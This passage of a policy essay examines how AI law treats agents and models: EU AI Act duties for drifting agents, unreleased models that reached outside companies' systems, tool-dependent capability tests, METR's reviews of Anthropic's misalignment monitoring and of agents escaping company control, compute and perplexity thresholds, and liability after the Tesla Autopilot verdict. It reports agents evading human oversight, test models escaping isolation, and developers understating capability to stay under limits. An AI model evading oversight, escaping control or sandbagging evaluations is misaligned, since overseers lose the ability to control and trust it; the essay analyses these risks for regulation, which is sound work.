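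A Chinese criminal judgment about obscenity has no authority under the EU's AI Act, but the Act would divide responsibility in a similar way. It would treat the app's developers as the provider of the system but not of the model, however much they changed the prompts. That is sensible for this kind of harm, because the developers chose the prompts and could have removed them, while the model's maker might never have seen them.

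### Agents whose behaviour drifts

Nannini and colleagues go much further on agents that change while in use, arguing that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. This could happen if the recruitment agent kept notes on which candidates the recruiters accepted and consulted them when ranking new applicants. After six months, the notes might lead it to favour people who resemble earlier hires, even though nobody had retrained the model or edited the prompt.

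The argument runs as follows:

1. A provider must show in the conformity assessment that its system meets the requirements, and the assessment covers only a certain range of behaviour.
2. An agent can leave this range by building up memory, combining its tools in new ways or finding ways around human oversight.
3. If the provider cannot detect this, it cannot tell whether a substantial modification has occurred.
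4. It also cannot show that the agent is still accurate and robust, or that people can oversee it effectively.
5. The provider therefore cannot lawfully put such an agent on the EU market.

They accept some adaptation. An agent may choose between documented tools, or look up different documents for different applicants, if its provider foresaw and tested this. Further training on customers' data is more doubtful unless the provider planned for it. Unplanned drift is the main problem, because EU product law developed around separate events such as a firmware update, and no one can name the day on which the recruitment agent became a different product.

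One objection is that a provider that cannot trace what its agent does almost by definition cannot prove compliance, so the argument matters only if many agents are "untraceable". The recruitment agent's notes are stored text, and the vendor could save a copy every night. Nannini and colleagues recommend such snapshots, along with continuous monitoring and automatic alerts. But a record of every change does not show which changes are harmful, and they point out that researchers have hardly any validated methods for evaluating several agents that work together.

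A provider could also argue that notes are input, so the agent is the same system responding to different information. This would weaken the claim that drift is a substantial modification. But the agent would still have to meet the requirements on accuracy and human oversight, which also apply while it is in use. Classifying the cause as input also does not help an applicant whom the agent ranks unfairly. The fourth step of the argument therefore seems stronger than the third.

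Under Article 43(4), if a vendor declares in advance that the agent will learn from recruiters' choices and sets limits on how far its rankings may change, learning within those limits is not a substantial modification. The vendor must still be able to measure those changes, so this resolves Nannini and colleagues' concern only for agents that somebody monitors.

A recruitment vendor could do a simple version of that monitoring by keeping 1,000 old applications and a copy of the agent as first sold. Language models give slightly different answers each time, so the vendor would run the copy repeatedly and might find that it shortlists between 190 and 210 people. If the current agent shortlists 260 from the same applications, the agent has changed. If it still shortlists about 200 of them, but a higher proportion of new applicants, the applicants have probably changed. The vendor would need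 to disconnect the email and calendar tools before testing, or the agent would invite people to interviews. It would also need other tests for behaviour that a shortlist does not reveal, such as searching applicants' social media.

### New dates and unfinished guidance

Nannini and colleagues also describe the ban on untraceable agents as current law, which is premature. The duties for high-risk systems had not begun to apply when they wrote in April 2026, and EU lawmakers have since postponed them. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

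Older agents may be exempt for longer, because high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The Commission's May draft gave the cut-off as 2 August 2026, although lawmakers had not yet formally adopted the postponement. An agent whose behaviour drifts because of its own notes has arguably not changed in design, so the rule could exempt the kind of system that most needs checking. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

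The Commission has published little about agents since April. Its May draft guidelines cover linked agents in one sentence and address only whether a system is high-risk, not how a provider should control drift. Companies could comment on the draft until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version. The Commission has also announced separate guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities between suppliers, both listed in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The Commission's page about agents still describes its views as "only preliminary". The Commission has invited bids for technical help with evaluating agents' safety and security.

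The delay gives the Commission time to answer practical questions before the duties apply. A vendor designing a recruitment agent now needs to know whether to save the agent's memory, how often to rerun old applications, and how much change is too much. Building these features in from the start will cost less than adding them in late 2027.

### Models that nobody has released

It matters when the duties begin, as well as which parts belong to a system. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each reported that AI models being tested had reached the systems of outside companies.

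The European Commission says the Act already covers models still in testing. It told Joana Soares that providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who sees no clear consensus on how the EU's powers apply to such models. He points out that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market. A model that its developer has never offered to anyone does not obviously fit those concepts.

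The text of the Act partly supports each side. Article 2(1) covers general-purpose models placed on the EU market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point, but not "testing in real-world conditions". One could argue that a test becomes a real-world test once the model reaches a real company's computers.

The Act's definition of real-world testing weakens that argument. It covers temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A developer who meant to keep the test isolated was not trying to test anything on the outside company. The definition also concerns AI systems rather than general-purpose models, which have no regulated route for such tests. Schnurr notes that only high-risk systems have one.

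The Commission has a better argument in the Act's preamble. Recital 97 indicates that a company can use its own model for purely internal processes without taking on a model provider's duties, but Schnurr notes that this exemption excludes models with systemic risk. Lawmakers therefore seem to have thought that the most capable models need supervision even when no customer uses them. A recital can help a court interpret the law, but it cannot easily override an article that limits the law to models on the market.

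Regulators might partly reconcile the two views by asking, once a model is on the market, whether the developer managed the risks throughout training and testing. On this reading, a company that plans to sell a model has to act from the beginning as if the duties applied. But a developer that abandons a model after an accident, or uses it only internally, might never have to answer that question. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have shut down one model and are using another.

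Ordinary product testing makes it harder to separate development from market release. Developers put unreleased versions on public comparison sites such as LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. They also send some users of an existing product to a new version and give selected customers private previews. Schnurr warns that treating all of this as a market release would burden developers who update their models often, while exempting all of it would undermine the Act. A supervised preview for a few engineers seems close to development, but sending a million customers to a new model is much closer to releasing it, even if the developer calls it an experiment.

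### Powers without a product to recall

The dispute affects what the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, can do after an accident. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these powers make little sense for a model that is still in the developer's data centre, because there is nothing on the market to recall.

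Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has sufficient powers but needs more money, expertise and political support to use them. Pandit would rather focus on preventing the next accident. He suggests that regulators check whether companies keep their commitments under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, and clarify which safeguards regulators can demand. One might be to restrict a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problem, which would work even on an unreleased model, unlike a recall.

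An earlier case raises doubts about whether regulators would even hear of an accident in time. Soares reports that Brussels has admitted that OpenAI did not submit a report required by the Act on a May 2026 incident involving models under test and RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. If the report was required, at least one duty under the Act extended beyond ordinary use by customers, which fits the Commission's view. But a reporting duty relies on the company to recognise the incident and report it. The AI Office also gained its enforcement powers only in August, so in May it had less power to insist on a report.

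The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by stating which duties apply before release and what event starts each one. If that event were connecting a model to the internet, the duties would miss a model that was supposed to be isolated but got out anyway. The start of a large training run is easier to date and comes before any testing, but developers would then have to assess models that turn out to be weak or that they never finish. The assessment could be short at first and become more demanding when the developer gives the model tools, so that most of the work would come when the model can first affect people outside the company.

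## Capability tests and compute thresholds for models that use tools

A rule that requires more testing once a model has tools works only if the tests include those tools. Developers publish scores from very different set-ups, and the same model can do badly in one and well in another. Lawmakers have mostly avoided this problem by ignoring tools and counting the computation used in training.

### Seven settings behind a score

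Anyone comparing two scores, or applying a limit to one, needs to know at least seven things about how the tester got them.

| Setting | What the tester should record |
|---|---|
| Weights | The exact version of the model, including any later training |
| Prompt | The instructions and any worked examples |
| Tools | Search, code execution and files, and what each can reach |
| Scaffold | How the surrounding software handles memory, splits up work and retries |
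| Number of attempts | How many tries the model gets, and who or what picks the best |
| Computation while answering | The effort setting, and any limit on tokens, time or money |
| Safeguards | Whether they are on, and how refusals count |

The effect of tools varies widely between tests. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many disciplines. The model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, web page retrieval and code execution, according to a summary also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. The set-up with tools also let the model work through up to 3 million tokens, so the tools may not account for all of the 7.9-point gain.

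Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 74.2% with tools on the same exam. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 65.0% with tools and 60.9% without, according to gmagazine. If Anthropic used the same tools both times, the new model is about 9 points better. Comparing the new model's score with tools to the older model's score without them would give a difference of about 13 points.

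Tools greatly raised Claude Fable 5's score on a test of 100 real-world tasks involving PDF files. The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the model passed 29.8% of the tasks under the strict standard without tools, 72.7% with an internal scaffold and 87.6% with Python tools. Reading PDFs is harmless, but on a test of a dangerous ability with a limit of 60%, a model with these scores would have been judged safe without the scaffold or tools and unsafe with either.

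Safeguards also change scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 60.9%. The website gmagazine attributes the gap to interventions by the safeguards.

A model's test score also depends on what happens after a refusal. When Fable 5's safeguards flag a message, Anthropic can pass it to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 this way and ranked it first, but about 8% of the tasks went to Opus 4.8. The score therefore reflects both models, which is useful to a customer, who gets both, but less useful to someone who wants to know what Fable 5 can do. According to deeplearning.ai's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's standing dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately.

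A tester can also let a model think for longer. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task at its highest effort setting. It wrote 275 million tokens across all the tests, nearly four times the median for comparable models. A cheaper test of the same weights might miss abilities that a user willing to spend more time and money would find.

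More attempts help for a simple reason. If a model succeeds on one attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. The extra attempts only help a user who can tell which one succeeded. A hacker can see at once whether an attack worked, but a student with ten different answers to an exam question may not know which is right.

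### TasteVal and the fixed coding agent

Testers can find out what one part of a system contributes by keeping the other parts fixed, as researchers did when they froze the software around a dish of neurons. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) applies this idea to AI research. A model might be good at research because it writes code well or because it chooses useful experiments, and the test is designed to measure only how well it chooses experiments.

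Two agents divided the work. The model under test, called the Researcher, read a problem and described an experiment in words. The Coder, which was Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, wrote the program, ran it on a single graphics processor and reported the result. The Researcher then decided what to try next. A run ended when the experiments had used 40 hours of processor time or when 120 hours had passed.

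The eight tasks cover work such as selecting data to train a language model. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who took the Researcher's place under the same limits and with the same Coder. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models. The result is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = processor time the expert needs for a given score / processor time the model needs for the same score

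Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the time each took to reach the weaker run's final score. If the expert used the full 40 hours and the model reached the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is equivalent to reaching the expert's final score in about 17 hours instead of 40.

The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. In the same runs, the quality of their final results, regardless of processor time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. A regulator who tracked the multiplier would be much more alarmed than one who tracked the quality of results.

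Splitting the work could have held the models back, because the Researcher never sees the code. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs as a single agent. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder, so they found no sign of a loss. But the Coder was also Opus 4.8, and a model that codes much better might lose more by handing over the programming.

Three other results show how much depended on the remaining settings.

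- Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, for at least 200,000 tokens or until the current experiment finished. It became 1.38 times as efficient, for 53% more money. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be nothing.
- On four tasks, they hid the method of scoring, as real research often does. The multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had worked with the scoring method in view.
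- Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated this as missing data, which makes sense for measuring ability. A customer with that task would have got nothing.

TasteVal is a good way to compare how models choose experiments. It is less informative about how fast an AI company could make progress, because the company would replace the Coder with a better model too. The tasks are also unusually easy to check, which probably makes the models look better than they are. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a wholly new idea, though none of the human experts' did either.

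### What METR could see at Anthropic

An outside tester can choose these settings only as far as the developer allows. METR has examined Anthropic's models several times in 2026, with different access each time. Before the release of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model over an online connection and used five tasks. This kind of access lets a tester choose the prompt, tools and scaffold, but not learn how the company's own staff use the model or whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved.

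METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), concerned that second matter. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The danger depends on the model, what staff let it do and how the company monitors it. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could examine Anthropic's description of this larger system but not the system itself.

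Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. A more capable model in the same surroundings would therefore remove the main reason for their conclusion. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

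The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

Anthropic gave METR more access for a later assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of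 the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help competitors.

The evidence a company shares with reviewers can also be weak. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had supported its claim with a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR relied partly on its own tests and on what had happened since the model's release.

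### What counts towards the legal thresholds

Training compute is much easier to use in a law than capability tests, because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the presumption of systemic risk starts at 10^25 FLOP, while California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53.

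| Item | Does it count as training compute? |
|---|---|
| The original training run | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Yes |
| Generating artificial training data | Yes in the EU, under Recital 111; California's law does not mention it |
| Computation while the model answers users | No |
| Search engines, code execution and other tools | No |
| The training of other models that work alongside it | No |
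| Living neurons | No, because they do not perform the operations that the laws count |

Excluding the computation used to run a model matters more now that models spend longer on each answer. Suppose a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. If the developer lets the model write 200,000 tokens before answering instead of 2,000, each answer takes roughly 100 times as much computation. The model may become much better at hard problems, but the total counted toward the threshold is still 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer used the long answers to train the model further, the computation used to write them would count in the EU.

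EU law can take tools into account. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and Annex XIII of the Act lists the tools a model has access to among the factors the Commission may consider. This is sensible, but someone has to notice the model first, and only developers of models above the threshold have to announce them. California has no similar power to designate individual models.

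### Three models of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each

Suppose a company builds an agent from three models. One plans the work, one writes code and one checks the results, and each took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The total is

3 × (4 × 10^24) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 20% above the EU threshold, but the threshold applies to each model separately, and each is at only 40% of it. The company therefore avoids the presumption of systemic risk. Sun and colleagues propose counting trained parts as one model only if they cannot produce their results separately. A planner, a coder and a checker can, so they would still count as three models. Combining them would make no difference in California, where even the total is only 12% of the 10^26 threshold.

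The result would be different if the company had used the same computation to train one model in three successive stages of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each. That model would have a cumulative total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and would be presumed to pose systemic risk. Nobody can tell from the totals whether the single model or the agent would be more capable.

Lawmakers could close this gap by adding up the training compute of all the models in a product, but the total would be a poor guide. A travel app with three translation models would cross the threshold without being able to do anything new. Models that are safe individually may be riskier in combination, but their total training compute does not show whether they are.

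### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Another response is to apply the threshold to companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The law would cover a company based on a feature of its business as a whole, such as its annual spending on AI research and development. The company's duties would then apply to all its relevant activities, whichever model was involved.

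This approach deals with several of the problems above. If the company with three models spent enough overall, it could not escape the rules by dividing its training between them. The law would also cover models that a developer uses internally and never sells, which fit awkwardly into rules about products on the market. Some safety measures already cover a whole company. For example, a developer has one security team to protect its model weights from theft, not one per model. A university or small start-up that trained one unusually large model would not need a legal department.

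METR has already piloted an assessment of this kind. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and the risk that such agents could escape the companies' control. METR assessed the companies' use of AI over a month instead of waiting for a model release. The pilot suggests that such an assessment is possible, but it is weaker evidence that a reluctant company would cooperate, because all four took part voluntarily.

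Critics worry about small companies with powerful models. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a working group appointed by California's governor argued against general thresholds based on a developer's size. Such thresholds could exempt a small AI company while covering a large company from another industry that was just starting to experiment with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's measure avoids the second problem because it is based on AI spending, but a company that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model could still fall below the threshold.

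Revenue is a worse measure than research spending for this purpose. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no product has no revenue, so California would not treat it as a large developer even if it trained the world's most capable model. SB 53 partly makes up for this by placing lighter duties on every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue.

The harder problem for entity-based rules, as for the EU's rules on agents, is that the company that trains a model may not be the one that gives it tools. If a small software company connects a large developer's model to a laboratory robot, regulators could examine the developer thoroughly without ever seeing the robot. Rules about developers would need to work together with rules about systems, and somebody would still have to test what the developer's models can do.

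### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed measuring how well a model has learned instead of how much computation it took. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued for this on 22 November. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise only once developers had shown adequate safeguards.

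The measure is perplexity. Before a developer trains a language model to be a useful assistant, it trains it to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. To measure perplexity, the developer gives this raw model text that it has not seen and records the probability p that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. Over N tokens, the loss is the average

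L = −(1/N) × Σ log p

and perplexity is e^L. A lower loss means better prediction. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. With natural logarithms, this means that the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

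*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of what AI can do draws on what it learns in pretraining. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. That uncertainty is the best argument for using loss as the measure, because nobody can write a test for an ability nobody has thought of. He suggests that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

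Perplexity also captures progress that a compute threshold such as 10^26 operations misses, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computation. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer rate, compared with nearly three years at the older one.

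Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and added Anthropic's own, but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train a model to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

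| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first two have the same loss, but o1 is far more capable. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would have missed most of the progress in that period.

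Pachocki's measure, perplexity, describes the bare model before it has learned to reason at length or use tools, while Kaplan's index is closer to the system people use. If perplexity is the test, the additions (X in the formula for what a test misses) include later training and everything built around the model.

Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". One plausible reason is that such training rewards results, so a model can learn to get them in ways its developers did not intend.

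In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights and fitted a line predicting each model's score on a common capability index from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 points a year. The best public models were gaining 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a fixed limit (interval 35% to 75%). He concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, because developers would put more effort into whatever it did not cover. Halving it might still be worthwhile. Ivanov is unsure whether his result applies to the leading companies' models, which are not public.

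The companies' figures are not comparable either. Each company measures loss on its own private code and splits text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. If one company splits 1,000 characters into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another splits the same text into 400 tokens with an average loss of 0.50, both have a total loss of 200. The two models predict the text equally well, but the second looks much closer to the limit. Dividing total loss by characters instead of tokens solves this, and an outside evaluator could test every company's model on the same secret text.

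It would be harder to stop developers from making their models look worse. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other. A company would use a subtler method. Tests of the working system have a similar weakness, since a developer who wants a low score can leave out the best tools or give the model too little time.

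Pachocki would base limits on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan also wants several measures, including how well models evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. There is still disagreement about which measure should be grounds for stopping a company. Loss would make a good first trigger because it can be measured early, before a developer has spent months on later training, and with far fewer settings than a test with tools. But a developer whose model stayed within the loss limit should still have to test the finished system, with the tools and effort that its own staff use, before putting it to use.

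Someone also has to check the numbers. The Rupture Brief notes that Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside verifier, while Kaplan's reply raises the possibility of evaluators who work inside the companies. These evaluators could run both kinds of test themselves, but METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that the agreement would also need to specify which results they may publish.

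## Liability for harm after the Tesla verdict and the EU's new product liability law

A regulator setting a threshold or designing a test has to define a system's boundary before anyone knows what will go wrong. A court hearing a claim for damages does so afterwards, when it knows which parts were involved in the harm. It can consider the software, its connected tools and its user together, and divide the blame among them.

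A court acts only after someone has been hurt and sued, and it examines only what the two sides present. Liability can still prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car within its lane and controls its speed. It is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road, be ready to take over at any moment and accept legal responsibility for the driving. The driver is a human in the loop, like the bank clerk who checks a credit score, but may have only a second or two to catch a mistake.

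On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged near Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing next to it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking. The victims in the later case were harder to blame because they were bystanders. Parameter's *Federal judge upholds $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately, but the jury still had to decide how much of the blame was his.

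Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate argued that Autopilot had three design defects:

- Tesla let drivers use it on roads like this one, when it could have restricted it to suitable roads by location (geofencing).
- It checked whether drivers were paying attention by detecting their hands on the wheel, and did not use a camera to see where they were looking.
- Its automatic emergency braking reacted only to objects in the car's lane, not to a vehicle parked off the road.

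They also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately.

Tesla (2025) argued in a motion after the trial that its car met or exceeded industry standards and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. McGee had not read Tesla's warnings, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrides the car's cruise control. Tesla warned that verdicts like this would discourage manufacturers from introducing safety features, because any such feature may embolden a few reckless drivers.

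McGee's use of the accelerator is a good defence against the complaint about braking, since a car should usually obey a driver who presses it, but a weaker one against the other two complaints. A camera might have detected that he was looking down and warned him before he reached the junction, and with geofencing the car would not have been steering for him on that road. Nobody can prove that he would then have left the phone alone. But his admission does not clear Tesla either, because the plaintiffs argued that the design made it too easy not to pay attention.

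Florida courts ask whether a product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect and also weigh its risks against its benefits. A company's publicity can affect what consumers expect. Tesla objected that the jury had heard Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving cars, saying they were irrelevant to a car built in 2019.

### From $129 million to $242.57 million

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, which left 67% for McGee. *Benavides v. Tesla*, on the website CarComplaints, gives the award against Tesla as $242,570,000. Of this, $200 million was punitive damages, which punish a defendant and do not compensate anyone for a loss. The remaining $42.57 million was Tesla's share of the compensation, so the total compensation was

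$42.57 million / 0.33 = $129 million

Of the $129 million, the jury put Angulo's damages at $70 million, which leaves $59 million for Benavides Leon's death. Tesla does not have to pay McGee's 67% share, about $86.4 million.

The 33% is a judgement about blame, and no experiment could have produced it. Engineers could add a camera or a geofence to a simulation of the crash, but they would have to guess how McGee would have behaved.

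Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, writing that the evidence "more than supports the jury verdict" (CNBC, *Tesla loses bid to toss $243 million verdict in fatal Autopilot crash*).

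The case then went to a federal appeals court. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). A bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems had stalled in Florida's Senate in March.

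The table shows what Tesla would pay under the verdict and under the reductions it requested in its motion, in millions of dollars.

| Outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | 42.57 | 200 | 242.57 |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | 42.57 | 127.71 | 170.28 |
| Punitive damages capped at Tesla's share | 42.57 | 42.57 | 85.14 |
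| Total compensation cut to $69 million, with no punitive damages | 22.77 | 0 | 22.77 |

The three-to-one cap depends on whether the court applies it to Tesla's share of the damages or to the full $129 million. Three times Tesla's share is $127.71 million, well below the $200 million in punitive damages the jury awarded. Three times the full amount is $387 million, so that cap would not reduce the award.

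### Blaming the machine in California

Tesla blamed the driver. A company whose AI agent has no human operator might instead blame the agent, arguing that it acted on its own. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars this defence for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm.

Under AB 316, a software company can still argue that its agent did not cause the harm, that the company could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else shares the blame. The law prevents a jury from assigning part of the blame to the AI, but it does not determine how the jury should divide blame among the developer, the company that added the tools and the user.

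### What the EU now counts as a product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected the date in May 2026 from 9 December in the original text. Products already on the market remain under the 1985 directive, which did not settle whether software was a product.

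Under the Directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but need not prove that the manufacturer was at fault. Four of the Directive's terms determine how far liability extends beyond the program.

| Term | Meaning | Example in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Any movable item, including software, whether installed or used through the cloud | The finished agent |
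| Component | Anything, physical or not, that is built into the product or connected to it | The language model |
| Related service | A digital service that the product needs for at least one of its functions | A live feed of traffic data for an agent that plans journeys |
| Manufacturer's control | The manufacturer supplies a part or consents to its supply by others, or can still update the product | A search tool that the agent's vendor has built in |

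Sun and colleagues left open whether the external tools an agent calls belong to the system. The table gives a partial answer. For liability, a tool counts as part of the product if the manufacturer connected it or consented to the connection. The European Parliament and Council (2024) explain in the preamble that a manufacturer does not consent just by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid a tool.

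Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software. The content of a digital file, such as an e-book, is information and not a product.

### Defects that appear after the sale

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, the effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, and any ability it has to keep learning. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. This has much the same effect as AB 316.

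Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually avoid liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the sale. It can no longer do so if the defect comes from software, an update, a related service or a substantial modification within its control, or from its failure to supply a safety update. It may be excused if it supplied an update that the owner didn't install.

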